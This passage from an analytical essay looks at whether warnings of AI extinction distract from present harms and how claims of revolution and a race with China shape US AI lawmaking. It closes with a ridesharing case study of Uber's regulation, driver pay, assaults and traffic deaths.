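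One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause catastrophes, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant the impact would be, though not every experiment included every question.

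People remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophes, even when they had just read about catastrophe. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and that these harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, with a dash where the article gives no result.

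| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they adjusted their p-values to account for chance findings. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

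That drop matters because the weighting model predicts a similar pattern, in which ratings of a harm's impact fall while ratings of its likelihood don't. But the drop did not recur in the third experiment. Judging from the p-value there (0.45), the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement about each kind of harm instead of one chosen at random. Chance still seems the most likely explanation for the drop.

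The simple version of the distraction hypothesis, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, looks wrong. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years, and by 2024 the control group had heard them too. The ratings measured what people said, not what they would do. They also grouped several kinds of present harm together, so a fall in concern about lost pay could have gone unnoticed if concern about misinformation held steady.

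The headlines that mention only AI's benefits are closest to what companies usually promise, but the article gives no estimate of their effect on concern about present harms. Another researcher could calculate this effect from Hoes and Gilardi's data, which are publicly available in Harvard Dataverse.

The experiments also can't show how editors and legislators divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, cites the result as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals. The review leaves open whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

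### Attention and money outside the laboratory

Talk of extinction does not take up a large part of AI news coverage, which suggests that it isn't crowding out other subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news from around the world, found that societal risks received the most coverage, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental risks, although data centres already use a great deal of electricity and water. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage emphasised tangible harms more than research papers did. Neither study can show whether other subjects would have received more coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction.

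In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a survey of 330 people chosen to represent the US population, participants mentioned reduced employment 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. Warnings of extinction may not hold enough public attention to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

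Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches and charitable grants, which found that searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the field's best-known critics held steady or increased after that spring's burst of extinction coverage. Copyright may be an exception. In a simple statistical model, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations when searches for existential risk rose by one. Copyright searches still rose overall during the period, and the model could easily have missed other causes. But the distraction hypothesis seems most plausible for distributional issues like copyright, which rarely produce dramatic incidents.

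Grants for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so this is only early evidence.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the fast.ai reply in 2023, has since said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the argument was wrong about policy as well as individual opinion, because campaigners on safety and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, starting with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

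2026 was a harder test, because company leaders talked more about extinction. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) wrote in September that weeks of such talk had left Anthropic and OpenAI well placed to profit, but also described Americans worrying about their electricity bills and jobs. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that panic about AI paralyses efforts to address concrete harms, yet they report that New York State, San Francisco and several other places have temporarily halted data centre construction, as residents objected to the strain on land and power. These binding rules address a present harm and were adopted while extinction warnings were unusually prominent.

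### Whether worries about AI rise together

Fear of one effect of AI may make people more alert to others. Six of the seven changes in the table of headline effects are positive. Most are too small to count as evidence on their own, and several come from the same participants, but a distraction effect should have made most of them negative.

This may be because a story about AI escaping human control and a story about AI misjudging job applicants are both about AI, whereas research on the finite pool of worry mostly compares unrelated threats, such as a pandemic and climate change. In the experiments on optimistic and pessimistic texts, people also seemed to group very different AI products together. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protesters' posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use.

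People who specialise in extinction risk don't seem to have lost interest in other harms either. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong, an internet forum known for concern about extinction, found that discussion turned towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. Most people who posted there wrote about the full range of risks.

Some researchers think the solutions overlap too. Brauner and Chan write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price quotes two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology now can constrain people's later choices. For example, an agency that learns to inspect hiring software would already have staff and legal powers when a more dangerous system arrived.

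But people can worry about both present harms and catastrophe while their government acts on only one. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures help with only one kind of risk, and that removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Testing whether a model can escape human control does nothing for an illustrator who has lost her income. The two problems need different laws, experts and budgets, and the companies have more reason to resist the rules that would cost them money now.

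## How lawmakers respond to claims of revolution and of a race

Companies can tell legislators directly that AI is revolutionary, and legislators may then hold back from regulating it even though their voters are worried. Companies can also argue that rules must be light because a rival country, usually China, would otherwise win the AI race. The claim of revolution strengthens this argument, since losing the race matters most if AI will bring a new era.

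It is fairly easy to show that officials do less than worried voters want, but much harder to show that framing AI as a revolution or a race is the reason.

### What citizens would choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary AI policies. The policies varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, mixes the features independently, so a safety policy is no more likely than an innovation policy to come with government control. If people choose the safety policies more often, safety itself must be the reason.

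In the December 2025 survey, people chose a safety policy roughly 56 percent of the time and an innovation policy 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was similar whether the policies concerned AI at work, in policing or in war. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and not quite statistically significant in China.

People also preferred government oversight to company oversight and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government oversight, while Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits public preferences less well than the other major powers' approaches, even among Americans.

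None of the experiment's hypothetical policies came with a warning that a rival would get ahead. Americans who prefer safety in the abstract might choose differently if the alternative were a Chinese lead, but the experiment can't show whether they would. One result hints that rivalry matters. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

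The respondents who most resemble legislators, those with a good education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, answered a little differently from the rest. They favoured safety over innovation less strongly but were keener on government oversight. Some of the gap between voters and policy may therefore come from who holds office, regardless of what companies tell legislators.

### Two stories in legislators' inboxes

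Lawmakers receive far more information than they can read, so an argument first has to get their attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to test which kinds of message do this. They emailed about 7,300 American state legislators, randomly choosing one of six messages for each (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

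Some legislators received a story, and others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank. The stories and expert information stressed either technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty face match. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI.

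*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports in its abstract that stories raised legislators' engagement by 34 percent compared with the control group, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with the ethical messages as with the economic ones. If the race frame crowded out concern about harm, they should have engaged more with the message about competition, but they didn't.

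A click is a weak measure of scrutiny, though. A legislator may read about China and Robert Williams with equal interest and then vote for a China hawk's bill. The emails also came from a think tank with nothing to sell, and none asked legislators to oppose a rule. The experiment shows that, at least before ChatGPT, a story about one wronged man could get as much attention from legislators as a story about China.

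The same legislators then received a survey, which 129 of them, or about one in fifty, answered. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that respondents had to choose between two statements. One, which is close to what a company would say, called AI's benefits for innovation "tremendous" and its risks not too difficult to address. The other called the social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 73 percent chose the second statement, as did 70 percent of Republicans, and 65 percent of all respondents thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. Because so few legislators replied, those who already cared about AI are probably overrepresented.

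*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger surveys of county, town and township officials, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. The first questioned 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second questioned 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose significantly between them, while claims of a new era were prominent. It rose most among Republicans, a majority of whom supported regulation by 2023. The surveys questioned different people, and officials heard alarming news about AI as well as promises. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials become less concerned about a technology when they hear it is historic.

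Most of these officials also expected AI to harm jobs and worsen inequality. They favoured policies on AI-related unemployment in general but strongly opposed a universal basic income. Members of the public reacted similarly in Menon and Zhang's experiment. People may recognise a distributional harm and still reject the proposed remedy for reasons unrelated to hype.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI in general, or about its economic promise, Congress later did so too, but it did not follow when the public tweeted more about ethics. Ethics appeared in 28 percent of Congress's tweets about AI, about as often as innovation and more often than competition with other countries (13 percent), but in only 5 percent of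 the public's. These figures suggest that members were already talking about ethics and took their cue from someone other than the public on Twitter.

### Whose words the senators used

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 15 hours of testimony and argues that senators adopted the industry's ideas that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Leach counts ten industry representatives among the witnesses but gives the total as sixteen in one place and twenty-one in another, so the industry's share was either nearly two thirds or about half.

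The paper's best evidence is that a senator repeated a witness's promise about AI without its caveat. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped one day to help with climate change and cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer, without any such caveat.

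The same remark by Blumenthal also counts against Leach's argument, because he went on to say of the benefits that the senators "haven't really talked about them much". If he was right, benefits had not dominated the hearings up to then. Leach also points out that Senator Cory Booker and William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that the genie was out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed it from Dally, and the phrase is a cliché that anyone might use. The largest promise came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and not from a company. He put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

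Leach doesn't count how often each idea came up or how often senators challenged it, so the paper can't show that industry's terms prevailed. It does show senators using the idea of inevitability to dismiss a pause in AI development. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush without enough law enforcers. The comparison implies that development can't be stopped, but it also supports stronger enforcement. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license companies that build advanced AI. Blumenthal had repeated the grandest promises about AI, but he also asked for some of the strictest rules, which Congress didn't pass.

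Leach argues that the hearings sidelined present harms, such as scams aimed at older people and the environmental burden on Black communities. But two of the six hearings dealt with present harms. One covered election deepfakes, and the other covered the future of journalism, where AI companies' use of news articles is a distributional issue. The four witnesses at the journalism hearing were a magazine publisher's chief executive, the heads of two media trade associations and a journalism professor. Freelance illustrators or call-centre workers would find it harder than publishers to send someone to explain their losses to the Senate. This bias in who testifies would exist even without executives' claims of a revolution.

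### The attempts to bar state AI laws

Since 2025 the main dispute over AI rules in Washington has been whether states may make them. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have passed laws of their own. AI companies' allies have tried several times to pass a federal law that would override, or "preempt," state laws.

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where Altman and other executives testified. Two weeks later the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules and still beat China. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted Congress to protect children online before it blocked states from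 enforcing their own laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Blackburn and the governors won by asking who would protect people in the meantime. They didn't need to deny that AI was historic or that China was a rival. Their question was a counter-frame, a message that makes a neglected consideration prominent again. Few votes on technology policy have been so lopsided, but the margin overstates the opposition because some senators who liked the ban joined the majority once it was clear that they would lose.

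Supporters then failed to put a ban into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. In it, he described a technological revolution in its earliest days and a race with adversaries to dominate it. He concluded that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

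The White House followed this in March 2026 with a framework for a federal standard that would be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, notes that the administration defended the framework partly by warning of "woke" laws in Democratic states. The administration cited Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to plan for severe safety risks. Together these laws cover both kinds of harm discussed here, and the complaint about wokeness is unrelated to a new era or to China.

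Two proposals in Congress in 2026 combined overriding state AI laws with new federal requirements for AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about advanced AI. The draft would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on the second, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes as combining a legal duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block model releases.

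| Date | Attempt to limit state laws | Federal rules offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Ban in the defence bill | None | Dropped |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None | Lets the government sue states, but leaves their laws in place |
| June 2026 | Three-year ban in the Obernolte–Trahan draft | Audits of leading companies | House Democrats rejected it |
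| September 2026 | Senate draft overriding state laws | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Not law by early December |

Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws have had to offer larger concessions. At first they offered nothing, but a year later the concessions included letting the government stop a product launch. If framing AI as a race were as powerful as its critics fear, the concessions should have shrunk. Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, with a federal standard and tougher oversight now possible.

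The bargain in the Senate draft might still leave some people worse off. A power to block dangerous models does little for a job applicant whom ordinary hiring software misjudges, and she could lose a state law that protects her. Congress would then be trading rules about a present harm for rules about a larger, more dramatic one. Similarly, the voter in the weighting model ends up supporting a strict regulator that has no power over lost livelihoods.

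The race frame may also have delayed a federal law that Congress would otherwise have passed, and a list of failed bans can't rule this out. But Congress has also tried and failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, so its slowness on AI doesn't need a special explanation.

### "The Era of Super Intelligence"

The president was much more receptive to this framing. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump said that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) quotes him promising not to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" and summarizing his policy as "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He compared warnings about AI to a hoax and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

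Trump signed the order a week later, after a summit with technology executives, who signed their own accord, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announces that the president "Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence", clearly presents the technology as the start of a new era. At the same time, Trump backed self-regulation by the industry and promised to keep the American lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

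This case best fits the suspicion that framing weakens official action even where the public stays worried. Walker reports that Trump pushed the new name amid protests over data centres and fears about jobs, even though advisers had warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms. But he had opposed state rules since at least December 2025, so the new name can't have caused the policy. The name looks more like an attempt to sell an existing policy to people who disliked it, and the election results don't suggest that it worked.

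The name "super intelligence" could still have legal effects. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). AI companies usually use the word for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in almost every field. If a statute on "super intelligence" kept that meaning, it would not cover a program that screens tenants. A definition that covered every existing AI product would put an exaggerated claim about those products into law. The deadline passed at the end of November. On 6 December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

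Congress seemed to be moving the other way in mid-September, shortly before Trump's speech to the United Nations. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development than before, though they may not act quickly. One person can adopt a frame overnight, but a bill needs the agreement of hundreds of people, many of whom answer to governors, parents and unions as well as to companies. So grand claims probably influence executive decisions more than legislation.

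### Money, ignorance and faith in growth

Lawmakers might treat AI companies leniently for reasons largely unrelated to framing. Companies that make grand claims also spend money on lobbying, as Uber and cryptocurrency firms did, and a legislator who listens to a donor may not care how the donor describes the product. Lobbyists' arguments may also matter less than critics assume. In four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures, policy expertise from lobbyists didn't change legislators' positions, but the same expertise from a legislative staffer did. Legislators seem to discount information from people with an interest in the outcome. If so, a chief executive's talk of a race with China should have little effect by itself, and much more once a fellow legislator or a president repeats it.

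Many officials also know little about AI. Most of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' surveys felt they knew too little about it to make decisions. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states with no AI laws were especially likely to open the links in the emails. Officials who lack staff may leave a technology alone for fear of getting it wrong, or they may ask the companies to explain it. If they ask the companies, their lack of knowledge adds to the effect of the companies' framing, because a legislator with no other source has little to compare it with.

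Lawmakers may also be influenced by a sincere belief in growth. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* found that states make less AI policy when unemployment and inflation are rising. Legislators in those states may fear burdening a growing industry, or they may be busy with the economy. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills on AI, which suggests ordinary party politics.

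Jacobson and colleagues show how party politics can weaken a bill. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps decide which defendants stay in jail before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers also opposed the bill, calling algorithmic bias "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The sponsor dropped the proof requirement but kept the public's right to inspect the software's records, and the bill passed unanimously.

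A 2019 Illinois law on AI in job interviews had bipartisan support when it only required employers to notify applicants and get their consent. When legislators proposed in 2021 that employers also report applicants' race, some Republicans voted against it, and critics cited the burden on small businesses. In the accounts of both states, the arguments that weakened or divided support were about race, cost and feasibility. The harm became controversial when a bill identified who suffered it, which is also when scrutiny becomes useful to the victims.

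Belief in growth is the hardest of these explanations to separate from framing, because the belief may have come from a company's promises. Schiff and Schiff's method could help separate them. Researchers could email legislators the same account of a local harm and the same draft bill, add a paragraph about the race with China to half of the emails, and compare how many legislators in each group co-sponsor the bill.

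## Ridesharing: disruption claims and the delayed count of costs

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, an app that connected passengers with licensed limousine drivers. By the end of 2015 it had more than 460,000 active drivers in the United States. Researchers have since had years to measure ridesharing's benefits and harms, so the case can be used to test each step by which a company's grand claims might lead to weaker rules.

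### Technology companies, not taxi firms

In June 2012, Lyft and Sidecar began letting people without a taxi licence give rides in their own cars for a suggested price. Uber launched a similar service, UberX, a month later, but set the fares itself. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017) recount in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* that all three called themselves software companies and argued that the rules for transport companies therefore didn't apply to them.

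Lyft also used the language of sharing. Its early slogan was "your friend with a car", and its drivers fixed large pink moustaches to the front of their cars. The slogan made a driver sound like someone who wouldn't need a medallion, the permit New York requires for each yellow cab.

In BuzzFeed News' *The Trouble With The New "Share Economy"*, Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, described the opposition as "existing, incumbent" firms trying to "slow down or stop the innovation". Many taxi owners did want to keep competitors out. But describing the dispute as one between innovators and incumbents leaves no obvious place for Uber's own drivers, who were neither.

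The grandest claim came from John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, who predicted in a 2016 essay that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. The forecast failed, and most households in almost every large American city still own a car. Zimmer's essay is revolutionary framing in the full sense, while calling Uber a software company claims only a break with the past. The software claim mattered more legally, however, because taxi regulation depended on what kind of business the company was.

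In September 2013, California's Public Utilities Commission rejected Uber's argument that it was only a smartphone application. But the commission still gave Uber much of what it wanted by creating a new legal category, the "transportation network company", with lighter rules than cities imposed on taxis.

The argument that ridesharing companies only provided software was weakest when someone died. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver in San Francisco struck and killed Sofia Liu, who was six. Uber denied liability because the driver had no passenger. Reporters asked who was responsible for a driver waiting for a fare, and by September 2014 California had passed a law requiring insurance from the moment a driver turns on the app.

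### Who wrote the rules

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses "in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan", including Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban", and mobilise their users for political support. The paper describes how Uber rallied riders and drivers around the world and used their support as leverage over politicians. Growing too big to ban takes time, and a company gains time while officials argue about whether an old law covers it.

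This doesn't have to be bad for democracy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that regulatory entrepreneurs also create openings for democratic feedback that earlier research overlooked. Taxi rules in many cities were old and protected medallion owners more than passengers, and it is hard to see who else would have made cities reconsider them.

The companies did attract attention. More than 100 municipal governments banned ridesharing firms or imposed moratoriums on them, according to *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024). But regulators eventually approved the new services in 31 of the 40 largest American cities (77.5 percent), according to *Uber Über Regulation?*.

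Uber and Lyft also bypassed city governments by turning to the states. In December 2014 they worked through the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates draft laws, to produce a model bill for state legislatures. *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the labor advocacy group NELP, traces this strategy to the tobacco industry and the National Rifle Association. It adds that mostly white legislatures were blocking local rules that helped drivers, most of whom were immigrants and people of color.

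Wen used software to compare the model bill with the 86 ridesharing laws that 49 states later passed. The average similarity was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical text. States where the companies hired more lobbyists passed laws closer to the companies' model bill, but how much closer depended on what other sources legislators could draw on. The table gives the modelled rise in similarity when the number of lobbyists goes from average to very high (two standard deviations above average).

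| Condition in the state | Rise where the condition was absent or average | Rise where it was present or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing on ridesharing | 294% | 9% |
| Local press coverage of its regulation | 172% | 38% |
| Staff, pay and time of the legislature | 152% | 29% |
| Lobbyists for taxi companies | 227% | 195% |

A score that averages 0.68 and cannot exceed 1 can't rise by 294 percent from its average, so the effect sizes mean little by themselves, but comparing them is still informative. Lobbying had a much smaller estimated effect where there were hearings and newspaper stories, while the presence of rival lobbyists made little difference. If that relationship is causal, press scrutiny weakened the effect of lobbying where it existed. It may not be causal, because reporters probably write more about a bill that politicians are already fighting over.

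Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the overall pattern "challenger capture". Uber first disregarded the existing rules without getting them repealed, then largely won the fight over new ones, which left taxis and ridesharing under separate regimes. Customers and drivers had no independent power in that fight. They relied on organised interests that wanted the same thing, often Uber itself, which mobilised large numbers of them to lobby for its preferred terms.

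By August 2016, 34 states had passed ridesharing laws, none of which dealt with labour, although drivers' working conditions were by then a prominent public topic. Collier and colleagues give a simpler explanation for this than the story of innovators against incumbents. Taxi companies were the organised opposition, and because nearly all American taxi drivers were also independent contractors, the companies did not want labour rules that might reach their own business.

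### What drivers earned

Drivers complained early and in public. In autumn 2014 they protested in several American cities against a 20 percent cut in fares, and in New York more than a thousand joined the protest and turned off their apps. Uber answered that lower fares bring more passengers and so preserve drivers' earnings.

Nobody outside the company could check this. Jonathan Hall, who ran policy research at Uber, and Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist, wrote the first systematic study, which Conversable Economist's *Who Are the Uber Drivers* (2015) dates to 22 January 2015. Uber paid Krueger for the work under a contract that gave him full discretion over the content, and the paper discloses both the payment and the contract's terms.

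The later version, Hall and Krueger's *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (2016), put average earnings in 20 markets at $19.35 an hour in October 2015, after Uber's fee but before expenses. Taxi drivers and chauffeurs on a payroll earned $12.56. Hall and Krueger estimated a driver's costs at between $2.94 and $6.46 an hour, depending on the car and whether the driver worked full-time, and concluded that Uber drivers probably earned at least as much as taxi drivers. They also found no downward trend in earnings between June 2014 and October 2015, which supports Uber's answer to the protesters. Their main theme was flexibility, and they reported that more than half of UberX drivers in these markets drove 15 hours a week or less.

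Even in Hall and Krueger's own figures, 44 percent of UberX drivers in New York worked 35 hours or more a week, compared with 17 percent across the 20 markets. The national picture of drivers as students and part-timers was therefore misleading for New York, the largest market.

The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission then asked all four large app companies for driver pay records and hired two economists to analyse them. Parrott and Reich (2018), in *An Earnings Standard for New York City’s App-based Drivers*, found that 85 percent of drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses. This was their contractor's equivalent of a $15 minimum wage, allowing for self-employment payroll taxes and some paid time off. Two-thirds of drivers had no other job, and 80 percent had acquired a car to drive for the apps.

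The two studies report similar hourly pay for New York drivers before expenses but disagree about the expenses. Hall and Krueger put gross pay at $23.69 an hour in 2015. Parrott and Reich calculated that a pay floor would raise it by 14 percent to $25.76, which implies about $22.60 beforehand. Their figures also imply expenses of about $8.50 an hour, above the top of Hall and Krueger's range, and net pay of roughly $14, less than the $15.74 that Hall and Krueger reported for New York taxi drivers on a payroll. The years don't quite match, and New York, unlike most cities, didn't let UberX drivers simply use their personal cars. The commission that sponsored Parrott and Reich's report also wanted a pay floor, and its staff checked the report for accuracy.

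Parrott and Reich also explained why pay stayed low while the business boomed. Passengers want a car within minutes, so companies need many empty cars nearby, and drivers earn nothing while they wait. New York's drivers had a passenger only 58 percent of the time.

The commission adopted a pay standard on 4 December 2018, five months after the report came out (Parrott, Reich and colleagues, *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*). *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) analysed 500 million trips and found that driver pay rose by about 9 percent in the standard's first year, while fares rose only slightly.

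In January 2017, Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had recruited drivers with exaggerated earnings claims. It had advertised a median income above $90,000 a year for UberX drivers in New York, where the commission put the true figure at $61,000. The commission could challenge the claim under ordinary deceptive advertising law because the claim was specific and false.

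### Assaults and crashes

News outlets covered assaults much sooner than pay. In December 2014 a passenger in Delhi reported that her Uber driver had raped her, and the city banned the service within days. But individual cases didn't show how common assaults were. In April 2018 CNN found from police reports and court records that passengers had accused at least 103 Uber drivers in the United States of sexual assault or abuse over the previous four years.

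Uber published its first safety report in December 2019. It listed 5,981 reports of sexual assault, including 464 of rape, over 2.3 billion US trips in 2017 and 2018, or about one report for every 385,000 trips. The victims included drivers. Lyft did not publish its first safety report until October 2021. Neither company had to publish one, and Uber deserves some credit for going first.

Uber also chose which incidents to count in its public reports. In August 2025 The New York Times reported, based on sealed court records, that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct on 400,181 trips in the United States between 2017 and 2022. Uber's published reports for those years had disclosed 12,522 cases, all in the five most serious categories. Uber replied that about three-quarters of the larger number concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or comments on a passenger's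 appearance, and that it had not audited all the reports. Even so, Uber knew of far more reports than passengers could find out about.

Traffic deaths are a harder case because researchers disagree on whether ridesharing caused any. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, in *The Cost of Convenience*, compared American cities before and after ridesharing arrived and found that fatal accidents and deaths rose 2 to 3 percent, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. They suggest that ridesharing put more cars on the road, and they also found more driving, wasted fuel and delay. When the paper first drew notice in October 2018, Brasuell (2018), on the planning site Planetizen, called the result "far from the utopian ideal" that ridesharing's supporters had predicted.

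Anderson and Davis (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, using Uber's own monthly records of rides in each neighbourhood. They showed that Uber's presence in a city explains less than 3 percent of the variation in how much people in different neighbourhoods use it. Launch dates therefore capture little of the difference in use. Their results were inconsistent when they relied on launch dates, but with the detailed records they found a drop in deaths, mostly at night and on weekends. A later version, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), put the reduction at 5.4 percent in areas where ridesharing operates and valued the lives saved at $6.8 billion a year.

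The detailed records make Anderson and Davis's estimate more convincing, though outsiders can't easily check it without Uber's permission. The estimate also supports an argument Kalanick made in a 2014 newspaper column on drunk driving, which he wrote with the head of Mothers Against Drunk Driving. If a city kept ridesharing out for fear of crashes, some of its residents may have died as a result.

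| Harm | Early public signs | First overall estimates | Whose records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low driver pay | Protests over fare cuts, 2014 | January 2015 and July 2018 | Uber's in 2015, all four companies' in 2018 |
| Sexual assault | Individual cases by 2014 | December 2019 | Uber's |
| Traffic deaths (disputed) | Sofia Liu's death, December 2013 | October 2018 and July 2021 | Public records in 2018, Uber's in 2021 |

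For pay and crashes, the first count not produced or funded by the company came around four to five years after the first public signs of a problem. Outsiders have never had a full count of assaults.

### What the leaked files add

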